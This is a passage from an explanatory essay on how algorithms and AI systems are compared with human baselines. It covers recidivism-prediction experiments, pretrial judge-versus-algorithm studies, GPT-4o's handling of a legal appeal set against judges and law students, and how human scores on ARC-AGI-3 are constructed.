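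With 1,000 defendants and a base rate of 48%, the judge flags 520, of whom 312 reoffend. At a base rate of 11%, the judge flags about 428, of whom only about 72 reoffend. The judge is equally good at telling who will reoffend in both cases, but the second group includes far more defendants who won't, so more of them are flagged by mistake.

The real participants resembled this judge. They were right 62% of the time on the original question and 60% of the time on violent rearrest when they had no feedback. At a base rate of 11%, 60% accuracy implies a false-alarm rate between about 33% and 45%, depending on the hit rate. Participants without feedback must therefore have predicted a violent rearrest for between 29% and 51% of defendants. For those with feedback, 83% accuracy implies a false-alarm rate between about 7% and 19%.

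COMPAS's 89% equals the score of the trivial rule, so on this measure COMPAS added nothing beyond the knowledge that violent rearrest is rare. The same is true of the researchers' model. Lin acknowledged the problem in Yale Scientific's *An Algorithmic Jury*. The accuracy figures show that people predicted violence far too often, but not that COMPAS can identify the defendants who will be violent, which is what a court would want from it.

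Ranking measures can show this, because giving every defendant the same answer scores no better than chance. Lin and colleagues found that people without feedback also ranked defendants less well than the existing tools did, on both the COMPAS and LSI-R data. Yale Scientific reports that the algorithm scored 67% on a measure that allows for the base rate, presumably an AUC of 0.67, which is better than chance but much less impressive than 89%.

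### Why seeing outcomes helped when stating the base rate did not

The researchers told every group the base rate, but participants without feedback hardly used it. Psychologists call this *base-rate neglect*, which means judging a case by its details and giving too little weight to how common the outcome is overall.

Suppose that a certain age and criminal record are twice as common among people who reoffend as among people who don't. By Bayes' rule, they double the odds of reoffending. At a base rate of 48%, the odds rise from 0.92 (0.48/0.52) to 1.85, which is a probability of 65%. At a base rate of 11%, they rise from 0.12 to 0.25, a probability of 20%. The best answer to whether this person will reoffend is therefore yes at the higher base rate but no at the lower one. Someone who ignores the base rate and reacts only to the record will answer yes in both cases.

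Statistical models make this adjustment automatically because they are fitted to outcomes at the base rate. Lin and colleagues cite earlier psychological research that found people often make it too if they experience the frequency case by case instead of reading it as a number. Their own results fit this finding. Over 40 cases of possible violent rearrest, a participant with feedback sees only four or five rearrests. Participants with feedback gradually predicted fewer rearrests, and their accuracy rose over the 50 cases, most of all where the base rate was low. Where about half of the defendants reoffended, there was little overprediction to correct, which would explain why feedback made so little difference.

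Even so, after 40 cases with feedback, the participants were right about violent rearrest only 83% of the time. They would have been right 89% of the time by answering "no" to every case.

Feedback may have taught participants only that the outcome was rare. Someone who lowers every estimate by the same amount makes fewer false alarms but still ranks the defendants the same way. Participants who are still adjusting their estimates use the scale differently from one case to the next, so an early 40% may not mean the same as a late one. For this reason, the researchers calculated ranking scores only for the groups without feedback. The study therefore doesn't show whether feedback helped anyone recognise which defendants were more dangerous. Lin and colleagues suspect that ranking would be harder to improve.

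They use a distinction from research on learning to explain why this matters for courts. In a *kind* environment, people see the results of their judgements quickly and every time, so they can learn how often things happen without knowing why. In a *wicked* environment, the results come late or never. The experiment with feedback was a kind environment, but courts are mostly wicked ones. Lin told Yale Scientific that a judge deciding on bail would have to wait two years for the result and usually never gets it.

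To give judges better feedback, Lin and colleagues suggest that courts ask them to record their risk estimates and then regularly show them the outcomes, such as how many of the people they considered high-risk were rearrested. In the experiment, this kind of feedback raised accuracy on violent rearrest by 23 percentage points, but a judge who already rarely predicts violence would gain much less.

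### More information helped the models and not the people

The LSI-R data made it possible to test participants on fuller descriptions than Dressel and Farid's. The short version gave a person's age, sex and number of past arrests. The long version added ten risk factors, such as a serious drinking problem that interfered with work, each described in one sentence and presented in random order.

The researchers expected the longer descriptions to put people at a disadvantage. Goel, one of the four, told Scientific American (*Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*) that it is hard to combine so many facts in a reasonable way. People did end up at a disadvantage, but because the models ranked defendants better with the longer descriptions, while people's accuracy and ranking stayed about the same.

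Yes/no accuracy would have hidden this, because the models' accuracy barely changed either. Very few people in the LSI-R data have an estimated risk above 50%, so the best yes/no answer is nearly always "no", however much information a model has about them. Extra information can move someone's estimated risk from 10% to 30%, which changes their place in the ranking but not the yes/no answer. The longer descriptions raised the models' AUC by a statistically significant amount in both LSI-R datasets, but not the participants' AUC.

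Lin and colleagues also calculated what share of the people who will reoffend an agency would reach if it could supervise only half of the people on its list and chose the half ranked riskiest. Choosing at random would reach 50%. The results with the long descriptions and no feedback were as follows.

| Dataset | People | LSI-R | Researchers' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwestern state (9% returned to prison) | 58% | 74% | 80% |
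| Midwestern state (29% rearrested) | 57% | 62% | 66% |

About 176 of the 1,954 people on probation in the southwestern data returned to prison. A random half of the group would include about 88 of them. At the rates in the table, the half rated riskiest by human participants would include about 102, compared with 130 for the LSI-R and 141 for the model. This is much stronger evidence for the tool than any of the accuracy figures, because the trivial rule cannot produce such a result. The midwestern evidence is weaker because only about 90 of those 311 people were rearrested, so the LSI-R's lead of five percentage points amounts to about five people.

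The LSI-R is a poor comparison for the short descriptions because its score reflects ten factors, while participants given those descriptions saw only age, sex and arrests. The researchers' model is a better comparison because it could be restricted to the same three facts, and people generally ranked defendants about as well as it did. This supports the explanation that lay people do well when a few simple facts contain most of the information.

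The comparison on long descriptions is also uneven. The sentences rated each factor as low, medium or high, whereas the LSI-R uses numerical scores, so people had less precise information than the tool used. The model had the same information as the people, but before each prediction the researchers fitted it to every other case in the dataset. It was therefore trained on hundreds of outcomes from the same population, while these participants had seen none. An agency with good records could build such a model, so the advantage is realistic. But the model's lead over people reflects both its training and its ability to combine more facts.

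The paper is also inconsistent about what the long descriptions contained. Its introduction describes them as the short ones plus ten more factors, but its methods section lists only age, sex and the ten sentences, one of which covers criminal history. If the methods section is right, the longer version replaced the exact number of arrests with a rougher phrase, so people may have lost a useful fact while gaining less useful ones. This could explain why people failed to improve, but not why the models did better with the same descriptions.

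### From a probability to a yes

Participants in the replication gave probabilities, not yes-or-no answers. The researchers counted any probability above 50% as a yes, which assumes that participants would have used the same cutoff.

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, 531 online participants gave both a probability and a yes/no prediction of rearrest for offenders in Pennsylvania, 42% of whom were rearrested within three years. Participants predicted rearrest in 26% of the cases where they put the risk below 50%, and no rearrest in 9% of the cases where they put it above 50%. Only about a third always used 50% as their dividing line. These answers came after participants had seen an algorithm's estimate, but the pattern was much the same without one.

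Accuracy in Pennsylvania was similar for converted probabilities (59.2%) and the participants' own yes/no answers (57.6%). The participants' own answers had a higher hit rate (68% versus 60%) but also a higher false-alarm rate (49% versus 41%). With a base rate of 42%, the additional hits nearly offset the additional false alarms.

If the outcome were rarer, with a base rate of 11%, and the same rates held, the accuracy formula would give 59% for the converted probabilities and 53% for the participants' own answers. This is only an illustration, because real participants might adjust to the rarer outcome. But it suggests that the conversion in the replication did not lower people's accuracy, and that Lin and colleagues would have found at least as large a gap on violent rearrest if they had asked for a yes or no answer.

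### Two other tests of feedback

Biswas, Kolczynska and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data*, also ran a survey without feedback on Broward County defendants. Each participant saw a set of defendants balanced by race and by whether they had reoffended. Half of the participants were black and half were white. The participants' predictions were less accurate than those in earlier surveys but considerably fairer by the standard of *equalized odds*, which requires the same hit rate and false-alarm rate for both racial groups. Participants tended to slightly favour defendants of their own race.

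Biswas and colleagues attribute the differences from earlier surveys to the balanced sets and the lack of feedback. Because they changed both at once, we cannot tell from their survey how much of the lost accuracy came from removing feedback. Balancing could have lowered accuracy by itself. In Dressel and Farid's sample, 57% of black defendants and 37% of white defendants reoffended, so anything correlated with race helped prediction a little. In the balanced sample, about 47% of each group reoffended. Equal base rates also remove one reason for unequal false-alarm rates, so the gain in fairness does not necessarily mean participants were less biased.

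In *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, Duan, Ho and Yin (2022) randomly assigned participants to one of seven versions of the task, which let them separate the effect of feedback from that of the choice of cases. One version revealed the true outcome after each answer. Others asked people to spend at least 15 more seconds on the case, or showed them what earlier participants or a machine-learning model had predicted. The first experiment used the balanced cases and had 949 participants. The second used black and white defendants from Dressel and Farid's sample and had 910.

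In neither experiment did accuracy differ significantly between the seven versions (P = 0.18 and P = 0.09). This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' results, because close to half of the defendants reoffended in both experiments, and Lin and colleagues also found only a small effect at that base rate. Duan and colleagues also gave feedback less opportunity to improve accuracy. They measured accuracy over 20 cases per person, including the earliest answers, when participants had learned almost nothing. They also tested for any difference among the seven versions, which could miss a small benefit from one of them. Neither experiment tested predictions of a rare outcome, so the finding that feedback helps greatly in that situation still rests on Lin and colleagues.

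### The original researchers' replies

Farid told Scientific American that the replication took the role of feedback too literally, because judges, prosecutors, parole boards and probation officers use information about people that they accumulate over many years. Dressel pointed out that the online workers may have had no experience of the criminal justice system. On this view, the feedback in the 2018 experiment partly made up for the participants' lack of experience.

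This is a fair objection to treating people without feedback as stand-ins for judges. Professionals may know the local rearrest rate, or may have learned which kinds of case tend to go wrong. But the experiment also shows why years of work might not teach them this. Participants who read the base rate and then judged 50 cases without learning any outcomes kept overpredicting. A judge who hears mainly about people who return to court may even overestimate how common reoffending is. Neither team tested professionals, so the disagreement is about how much feedback judges get and what they learn from it.

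Dressel also questions whether the algorithms are good enough, even where they outperform people. She put the accuracy of COMPAS at around 65% and that of the LSI-R at around 70%, and called this barely better than people's predictions and too low for decisions that can keep someone in jail for weeks before trial. Her concern is reasonable, but accuracy is a poor measure of whether a tool is good enough. In the midwestern data, 29% of people reoffended, so always answering "no" would be right 71% of the time, and a tool with 70% accuracy could be either useful for ranking defendants or useless. COMPAS's 89% accuracy on violent rearrest is well above the figures Dressel criticizes, but it doesn't show that the tool can distinguish defendants who will be rearrested from those who won't.

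She also argues, in Yale Scientific, that nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial because of a risk estimate, however accurate. She praises a New York law that released people charged with nonviolent offences without bail, whatever their estimated risk. In the same article, Lin defends using algorithms to help judges, but says judges should also consider factors other than risk. Goel warned in Scientific American against concluding that the replication had settled the matter.

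Like the original experiment, the replication simplified the information that participants saw. Even the long descriptions contained only facts that the LSI-R uses because they help predict reoffending, and the researchers had sorted them into tidy sentences. Lin and colleagues accept that this is still structured judgement, and they call for experiments that include irrelevant or distracting details. The psychologist John Monahan, who was not involved in the study but had worked with one of the researchers, told Scientific American that he could not see how judges, who face so many possible risk factors and get no feedback, would match the algorithms. That is plausible, but participants who read ten extra facts did no worse than those who read three, and none of them had to deal with a contradictory police report, a victim's statement or a defendant in front of them.

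## Comparing algorithms with the judges who decide

Even if Dressel and Farid or Lin and colleagues had given their surveys to judges, the answers would not have shown how well judges do in court, where they see the defendant and have to decide what happens next. To compare an algorithm with judges at work, researchers use court records, which are plentiful but contain judges' decisions rather than their predictions. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports that the city's records contain 758,027 pretrial release decisions from November 2008 to November 2013.

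Judges also have information that the algorithm doesn't use. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges get a report on each defendant before deciding on release. Besides a risk score, the report contains a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and, in about 10% of cases, a warning from a pretrial officer, usually that the defendant seems to threaten the community. The score uses none of this. The extra information judges have can make their predictions better or worse. The paper gives whether the local football team won that week as an example of useless information.

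Judges may have aims other than preventing crime or missed court dates, such as the deterrence and retribution mentioned in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review. If two defendants are equally likely to reoffend and a judge jails only the one charged with a serious assault, the decisions may make sense given these other aims, even though they look inconsistent as predictions. Pretrial release is the easiest stage to study because the law often narrows the aims judges can pursue. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges deciding on release are allowed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, whereas judges at sentencing may pursue several goals at once. Even before trial, judges' decisions depend on more than predicted risk. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that adding bail recommendations changed judges'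 decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

### Selective labels

The hardest problem is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if the judge had released them. This is an instance of the *selective labels* problem, in which researchers can observe the outcome only if the human decided one way.

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them reoffend. An algorithm would also release 70, but not the same 70.

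| Who would release them | Defendants | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | 6 |
| Only the judge | 15 | 8 |
| Only the algorithm | 15 | Unknown |
| Neither | 15 | Unknown |

The judge's reoffending rate is 14/70, or 20%. If none of the 15 defendants whom only the algorithm would release reoffended, the algorithm's rate would be 6/70, or 9%. If all 15 did, it would be 21/70, or 30%. The algorithm could therefore be much better or much worse than the judge. It is better only if fewer than eight of those 15 would reoffend.

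The judge chose to jail those 15, perhaps because of something in court that the records leave out, so they may be more likely to reoffend than the 55 whom both would release. Of those 55, 11% reoffended. Assuming the same rate for the 15 would put the algorithm's overall rate at 11%, little more than half the judge's, but that estimate could be too low.

Real data can be just as uninformative. Angelova and colleagues estimated the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, assuming first that no jailed defendant would have missed court or been arrested if released, and then that all of them would have. The estimates ranged from 0% to 98%.

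### Learning from lenient judges

In New York, the choice of judge is close to random among cases in the same courtroom and shift, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the records of what those people did help to fill in the missing outcomes.

A more lenient judge might hear 100 similar cases and release 85 defendants, of whom 20 reoffend. Researchers can use the algorithm to pick the 15 riskiest of the 85 and count them as jailed. That leaves 70 released, as many as the strict judge released, and the outcome is known for all of them. If ten of the 15 reoffended, then ten of the remaining 70 did, a rate of 14% compared with the strict judge's 20%.

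Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used random assignment as one of several ways to compare New York judges with a boosted-trees model. In one simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. For the strict judge above, the first figure would mean 10 or 11 reoffenders instead of 14, and the second 17 people in jail instead of 30. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These are simulated results, not results from a court that adopted the model.

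In the invented example, the lenient judge had already jailed 15 people, perhaps because of something only a person in the courtroom could notice, and the algorithm benefits from that choice. The comparison is fair only if the strict judge could have noticed the same things. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, argues that Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that private information does not vary between judges and that all judges weigh the two kinds of error the same way for every defendant.

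Angelova and colleagues also use the differences between judges to estimate how the algorithm would have done with a given cut-off. For defendants with scores below the cut-off, they look at how misconduct changes from judges who release few of them to judges who release many, and extend the trend to an imaginary judge who releases them all. The estimate depends on how the trend continues beyond the data, but different ways of drawing the trend gave similar results.

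### Telling a mistake from a different aim

A judge who jails someone the algorithm would release may have misjudged the risk, or may put more weight on preventing missed court dates than the algorithm does. Rambachan shows that the judge's decisions alone are not enough to tell which. If every recorded fact about a defendant might affect what the judge wants, any pattern of decisions can be justified by some set of aims.

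Rambachan's test therefore assumes that some facts, such as a history of missed court dates, matter to the judge only as evidence of risk. The judge may still treat defendants differently because of other facts, such as race or age. Among defendants who are alike in those respects, a judge who predicts accurately will release everyone below some level of risk and jail everyone above it. No group the judge releases should then miss court at a higher rate than a jailed group would have if released.

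For example, suppose that 45% of the high-risk defendants whom a judge releases fail to appear in court. The judge also jails some low-risk defendants, and the records of more lenient judges imply that at most 30% of those defendants would have failed to appear. The judge could have reduced missed appearances without jailing more people by jailing some of the first group and releasing the same number from the second. Neither private information nor any view of how bad it is to jail someone needlessly can justify these decisions.

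Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, each of whom had decided at least 5,000. Between five and eight of them (20% to 32%) made systematic mistakes, depending on which facts about a defendant could affect the judges' aims. This range is adjusted for the risk that some of the 25 would fail by chance. The clearest mistakes all concerned defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. Judges did not distinguish enough between these two groups, and the test detected no mistakes for the defendants in between.

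These figures are minimums because the test catches only decisions that no permitted aim could explain. A judge can pass it and still predict badly. The result also depends heavily on which aims are permitted. When Rambachan and Ludwig treated a missed court date and a new arrest as the same kind of failure, at least 64% of judges made systematic mistakes. When they let judges weigh missed court dates, nonviolent arrests and violent arrests separately, the minimum was 20% again.

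Even where judges make mistakes, letting an algorithm take over every decision may not improve outcomes. Rambachan simulated replacing the judges who had failed the test with an algorithm, and scored the results by a weighted combination of missed court dates and pretrial detention. Because some outcomes are unknown, the comparison uses the worst result compatible with the data. Replacing these judges only in cases at the extremes of risk never made this worst result worse and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing them in every case could make it up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight needless detention received. The data therefore can't rule out that full automation would do harm, though they don't prove that it would.

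### What judges change when they have the score

Angelova and colleagues deal with differences in strictness more directly. For each judge, they set the algorithm's cut-off so that it would release the same share of defendants as the judge did, then compare the rates of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again). A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but prefers to release fewer people will match it exactly, so any difference in misconduct comes from releasing different people.

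The judges in this study saw the score and its recommendation before deciding, so the human baseline is a judge with advice. The study measures whether judges improved on the advice when they departed from it.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct 2.4 percentage points above what it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding it at random. The pattern was similar for missed court dates alone, new arrests alone and violent arrests alone, so the weaker judges were probably not just concentrating on one kind of misconduct.

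The best judges seem to have used helpful information that was not in the records. They overrode the score about as often as the other judges, and for defendants with similar records. To see whether information outside the records helped them, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The best judges did better than the algorithm's predictions of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse. In a survey, the best judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

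### A randomised trial of the advice

Researchers can also randomize which cases come with advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. They tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on nine factors covering age and criminal history. A formula turns the score into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no payment. The interim data cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

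Random assignment lets the researchers measure how advice affects errors even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. This number should be about the same in cases with advice and cases without it. If the judge gives a signature bond to 58 of those 75 without advice and to 60 with it, the number who get cash bail needlessly falls from 17 to 15. The researchers don't need to know the true number, because the fall would still be two if it were 80.

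In the trial, the PSA's advice did not measurably change the judge's errors. It had some influence, since the judge disagreed with the PSA in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 24% after seeing it. But the judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the PSA.

The researchers also asked how the PSA would have done on its own, but they could calculate only a range, because following its recommendations would mean releasing some people on whom the judge had imposed cash bail. The PSA was harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and following it would have led to more needless bail. The judge was not clearly better at avoiding the opposite error, a signature bond followed by a new offence.

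Whether the judge or the PSA is better therefore depends on how bad each error is. With new crime as the outcome, the data favour the judge if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a new offence. Below that ratio, the data do not clearly show which is better. They do not clearly favour the PSA at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

An earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) gives a ratio of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The second ratio means the judge does better even if a release followed by violent crime is almost three times as bad as needless bail. New violent crime occurred in 5% of cases, so a rule that recommends cash bail for 36% of defendants will mostly impose it on people who would not have been violent. The comparison is inconclusive if a release followed by violent crime is ten times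 as bad as needless bail.

Given the same facts from the trial data, Llama 3, an old, openly available language model, also recommended more needless bail than the judge imposed. The test used only one model and one set of instructions, so it does not show how current models would do.

### How the results fit together

The studies seem to disagree about whether algorithms are better than judges, but they measure different things.

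| Study | Algorithm | Human baseline | How the comparison treats strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Model trained on New York records | Judges as a group | Holds either jailing or crime constant |
| Rambachan | Rule based on models of New York records | Individual judges | Tries different costs for needless jailing |
| Angelova and colleagues | The city's own risk score | Individual judges who have seen the score | Gives the algorithm each judge's release rate |
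| Ben-Michael and colleagues | PSA recommendation | A judge with and without the score | Keeps the PSA's stricter cut-off |

The last column explains much of the apparent conflict between the results from the mid-Atlantic city and Dane County. A rule that imposes bail on 36% of defendants will tend to impose more needless bail than a judge who imposes it on 25%, even if both rank defendants equally well. Angelova and colleagues remove this difference in bail rates and test only the ranking. The Dane County comparison tests the ranking and the cut-off together, which is the relevant test for a county deciding whether to follow the recommendations as they stand. The PSA might look better with a more lenient cut-off.

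The two New York studies are easier to reconcile because they use the same court data. A model can greatly improve on the decisions of judges as a group even if only a fifth of them make mistakes that no goal could justify. Many of the other judges may also predict imperfectly, but not badly enough to meet that strict definition of a mistake. The New York data predate the state's 2019 bail reforms, and Rambachan and Ludwig caution that the results may not apply to decisions made since.

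Using a more complex algorithm probably explains less, because in the mid-Atlantic city the simple score predicted misconduct among released defendants almost as well as a model of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues used. Differences between judges may matter more. The Dane County trial compares decisions by the same judge with and without the score, so it provides little evidence of how other judges would respond. A skilled judge may have had little to gain from the advice, and weaker judges might have gained more by following it.

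### Should judges be free to override an algorithm?

An algorithm may do better than the human baseline when that baseline is the average judge, but worse when it is the best tenth of judges. Angelova and colleagues report both the average effect of overrides and the share of judges who improve on the algorithm. These two figures support opposite conclusions, and a hypothetical court shows why. Ten judges each release 1,000 defendants. Overrides raise the misconduct rate by 2.9 percentage points for each of nine judges and lower it by 2.1 points for the tenth. The average effect is a rise of 2.4 points, as in the study.

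| Policy | Change in misconduct per 10,000 released |
|---|---|
| Let every judge override | No change |
| Ban overrides | 240 fewer cases |
| Let only the best judge override | 261 fewer cases |

A ban on overriding the algorithm looks right when judged by the average, and it would prevent 240 cases of misconduct. But for the best judge, it would cause 21 additional cases. A court that could reliably identify this judge would do better to let only that judge override the algorithm.

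The best judges are hard to identify. In the mid-Atlantic city, they resembled their colleagues in demographics, political affiliation and experience, and the one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court would have to rely on each judge's record, and a judge chosen for an excellent record may partly have been lucky. The court would also need to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released, or it could mistake a strict judge for a skilled one.

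A court could restrict overrides in certain kinds of case instead of choosing between judges. Rambachan's results support automating decisions at both extremes of risk, at least for the judges who make systematic mistakes there. The Dane County data support a narrower change. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the best rule was to show the judge the PSA only when its scores for missing court and for new crime were relatively high and it also flagged a risk of violence. Even this rule lowered the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching weaker judges to focus on the facts that the best judges use, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, but they did not test whether this works.

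## Which people are counted: lay people, specialists, the typical or the best

As with the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, the verdict on an AI system can change with the people it is compared with.

In an early case from speech recognition, Microsoft and IBM each measured human error rates in transcribing the same recordings and got different results. A system whose error rate fell between the two figures had reached human level by one measurement but not the other, so the companies disagreed about whether anyone had achieved parity. In machine translation, a 2018 claim of parity failed when professional translators judged whole documents. Raters who see one sentence at a time can't notice that a name changes between sentences, and non-professionals may miss errors that a professional translator would catch.

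GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has separate human scores for specialists in each question's field and for skilled people from other fields. On chemistry questions, for example, a model that scores between the two does better than physicists but worse than chemists. Without the non-specialist score, a reader could not tell whether a model that scored below the specialists still did better than other highly educated people.

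### Like a judge or like a student

In law, unlike on a science test, specialists and outsiders may disagree about what counts as a right answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has long since replaced, an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. A war crimes tribunal had convicted a senior officer of aiding and abetting atrocities, and the appeal depended on whether the law requires the officer's help to have been "specifically directed" at the crimes.

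The experiment varied two things. The precedent supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it, and the defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal, at least as Spamann and Klöhn designed it. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The differences they report imply these rates of upholding the conviction:

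| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

GPT-4o and the students followed the precedent and took little notice of the defendant's character, while the judges did the reverse. GPT-4o differed from the students by an average of 11 percentage points across the four versions, and from the judges by 21. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o decides cases more like a student than a judge.

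Most of the distance between GPT-4o and the judges comes from the first row, where the precedent and sympathy for the defendant point in opposite directions. In the other three rows, GPT-4o was slightly closer to the judges (8 points away on average) than to the students (12 points). The first row is the most informative because it separates people who follow the law from people who follow their sympathies, and the difference there is statistically significant. But the reported figures imply that only ten judges saw this version, four of whom upheld the conviction, so the comparison with judges depends heavily on those ten people. The judges also upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal (86%) than when it favoured upholding (65%), which neither respect for precedent nor sympathy explains.

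In the written explanations, however, students discussed the effects of the ruling on future behaviour in 63% of cases, judges in 16% and GPT-4o in none. By this measure the model was closer to the judges. None of the three groups mentioned sympathy, though it seems to have influenced the judges' decisions.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other models or settings. The model was closer to the students than to the judges in 12 of these runs, and both exceptions used GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students but resembled neither group, since it differed from the students by 33 points on average and from the judges by about 60.

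The 100 runs of GPT-4o are also weak evidence of how a group of AI judges would behave, because they differ only by chance, whereas the 31 human judges differ in experience and outlook. Posner and Saran accept this limit on their statistics. A court system that replaced its judges with one model would lose those differences. Its decisions might be more consistent, but it would repeat any mistake in every similar case.

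Posner and Saran reject the conclusion that GPT-4o was a better judge than the humans because it followed the law more closely. If that were true, they argue, law students would also be better judges than professionals. This argument depends on treating professional judges as the standard. Someone who believes that judges should follow precedent and ignore sympathy could reply that the students decided this case better, even though they lack the experience to run a courtroom. Posner and Saran acknowledge that there is no objective standard for deciding which group was right. In the recidivism studies, researchers could check anyone's predictions against arrest records. No such check exists here, so choosing the human group also means choosing what counts as a good answer.

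For some legal questions, courts need the lay answer. Judges often have to decide what a "reasonable person" would have done or understood, and they usually have to guess. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, used language models to repeat three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. The models reproduced several patterns in lay judgement, and their answers about hidden fees were closer to those of ordinary consumers than to those of elite legal professionals. This is a success for Arbel's purpose, but a lawyer looking for expert advice on a contract would count it as a failure. The models were better at identifying which facts matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

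### What a human score of 100% means

Once researchers have chosen the people, they still have to combine many scores into one, and how they do this can greatly affect the result. One example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation publishes to test how well AI systems learn something new. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, over several increasingly hard levels.

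ARC Prize (2026) launched its game benchmark in March with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things. The AI figure comes from a formula that gives higher scores for finishing levels in fewer moves. The human figure means that for every game, at least two people on a panel of about ten completed all the levels.

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that any game that fewer than two testers could finish went back to its designer and did not enter the benchmark. The human score of 100% therefore follows from how the games were chosen and does not measure how well people play them.

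This rule lets in games that most people can't finish. If each tester has a probability *p* of finishing a game, the probability that at least two out of ten finish it is

1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9.

A game that only one person in five can finish has a 62% chance of passing, and if it fails, the designer can revise it and try again.

Individual testers did much worse than the panel. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 342 attempts. Of these, 145 (42%) completed the whole game. One game accounts for 54 of the attempts, and weighting every game equally gives an average completion rate of 45%. All ten testers finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. The testers were members of the public who came to a test centre in San Francisco, and the researchers excluded a few who rushed through the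 games without much effort. The private games, on which ARC Prize tests AI systems, are harder for people as well.

Even a 45% completion rate was far ahead of the AI systems in March. The best of the four models in the technical report scored 0.5%. The announcement's wording overstated how well a typical person does, but correcting it would not have changed the conclusion that people were far ahead.

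### The typical tester who finished

The scoring formula uses a different human figure. For each level, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of moves the AI made, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that doesn't finish gets nothing. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. A system that completes only the first four levels of a six-level game can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or 48%, however few moves it makes. The overall score is the average over all games.

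The baseline *h* is the median number of moves among only the people who completed the level. In the hardest public game, only two of the 14 testers finished the last level. ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle move counts when the number of finishers is even, so the baseline for this level is the slower finisher's count. The median of all 14 testers would be someone who never finished it. A system that matches the "median human" throughout therefore does much better than the typical tester.

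ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as its baseline. It switched to the median because one lucky early choice in a game could give someone a very low number of moves. Suppose the second-best player finishes a level in 20 moves, the median finisher in 30 and an AI system in 40. The switch raises the system's score from (20/40)² = 25% to (30/40)² = 56%, although it has played no better. ARC Prize reported that this change and a higher cap on level scores together added only about half a percentage point. But AI systems then scored close to zero, and a system in the middle of the range could have gained far more.

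In September 2026, the choice of statistic began to affect the conclusion. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model: 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which let it keep notes during a game, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. The 99.9% score puts GPT-6 Astra level with the median finisher. The 62.7% score makes the model appear to be still behind people because it is well short of 100%.

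An average tester would probably have scored less than 62.7%, though. ARC Prize lists how many levels each tester completed in the five public games with exactly ten attempts. Combining these counts with the level weights gives the testers' highest possible average score, which assumes they matched or beat the baseline on every level they finished.

| Game | Testers who finished it | Highest possible average score |
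|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| ar25 | 5 of 10 | 74% |
| vc33 | 6 of 10 | 71% |
| ft09 | 4 of 10 | 46% |
| ka59 | 3 of 10 | 44% |

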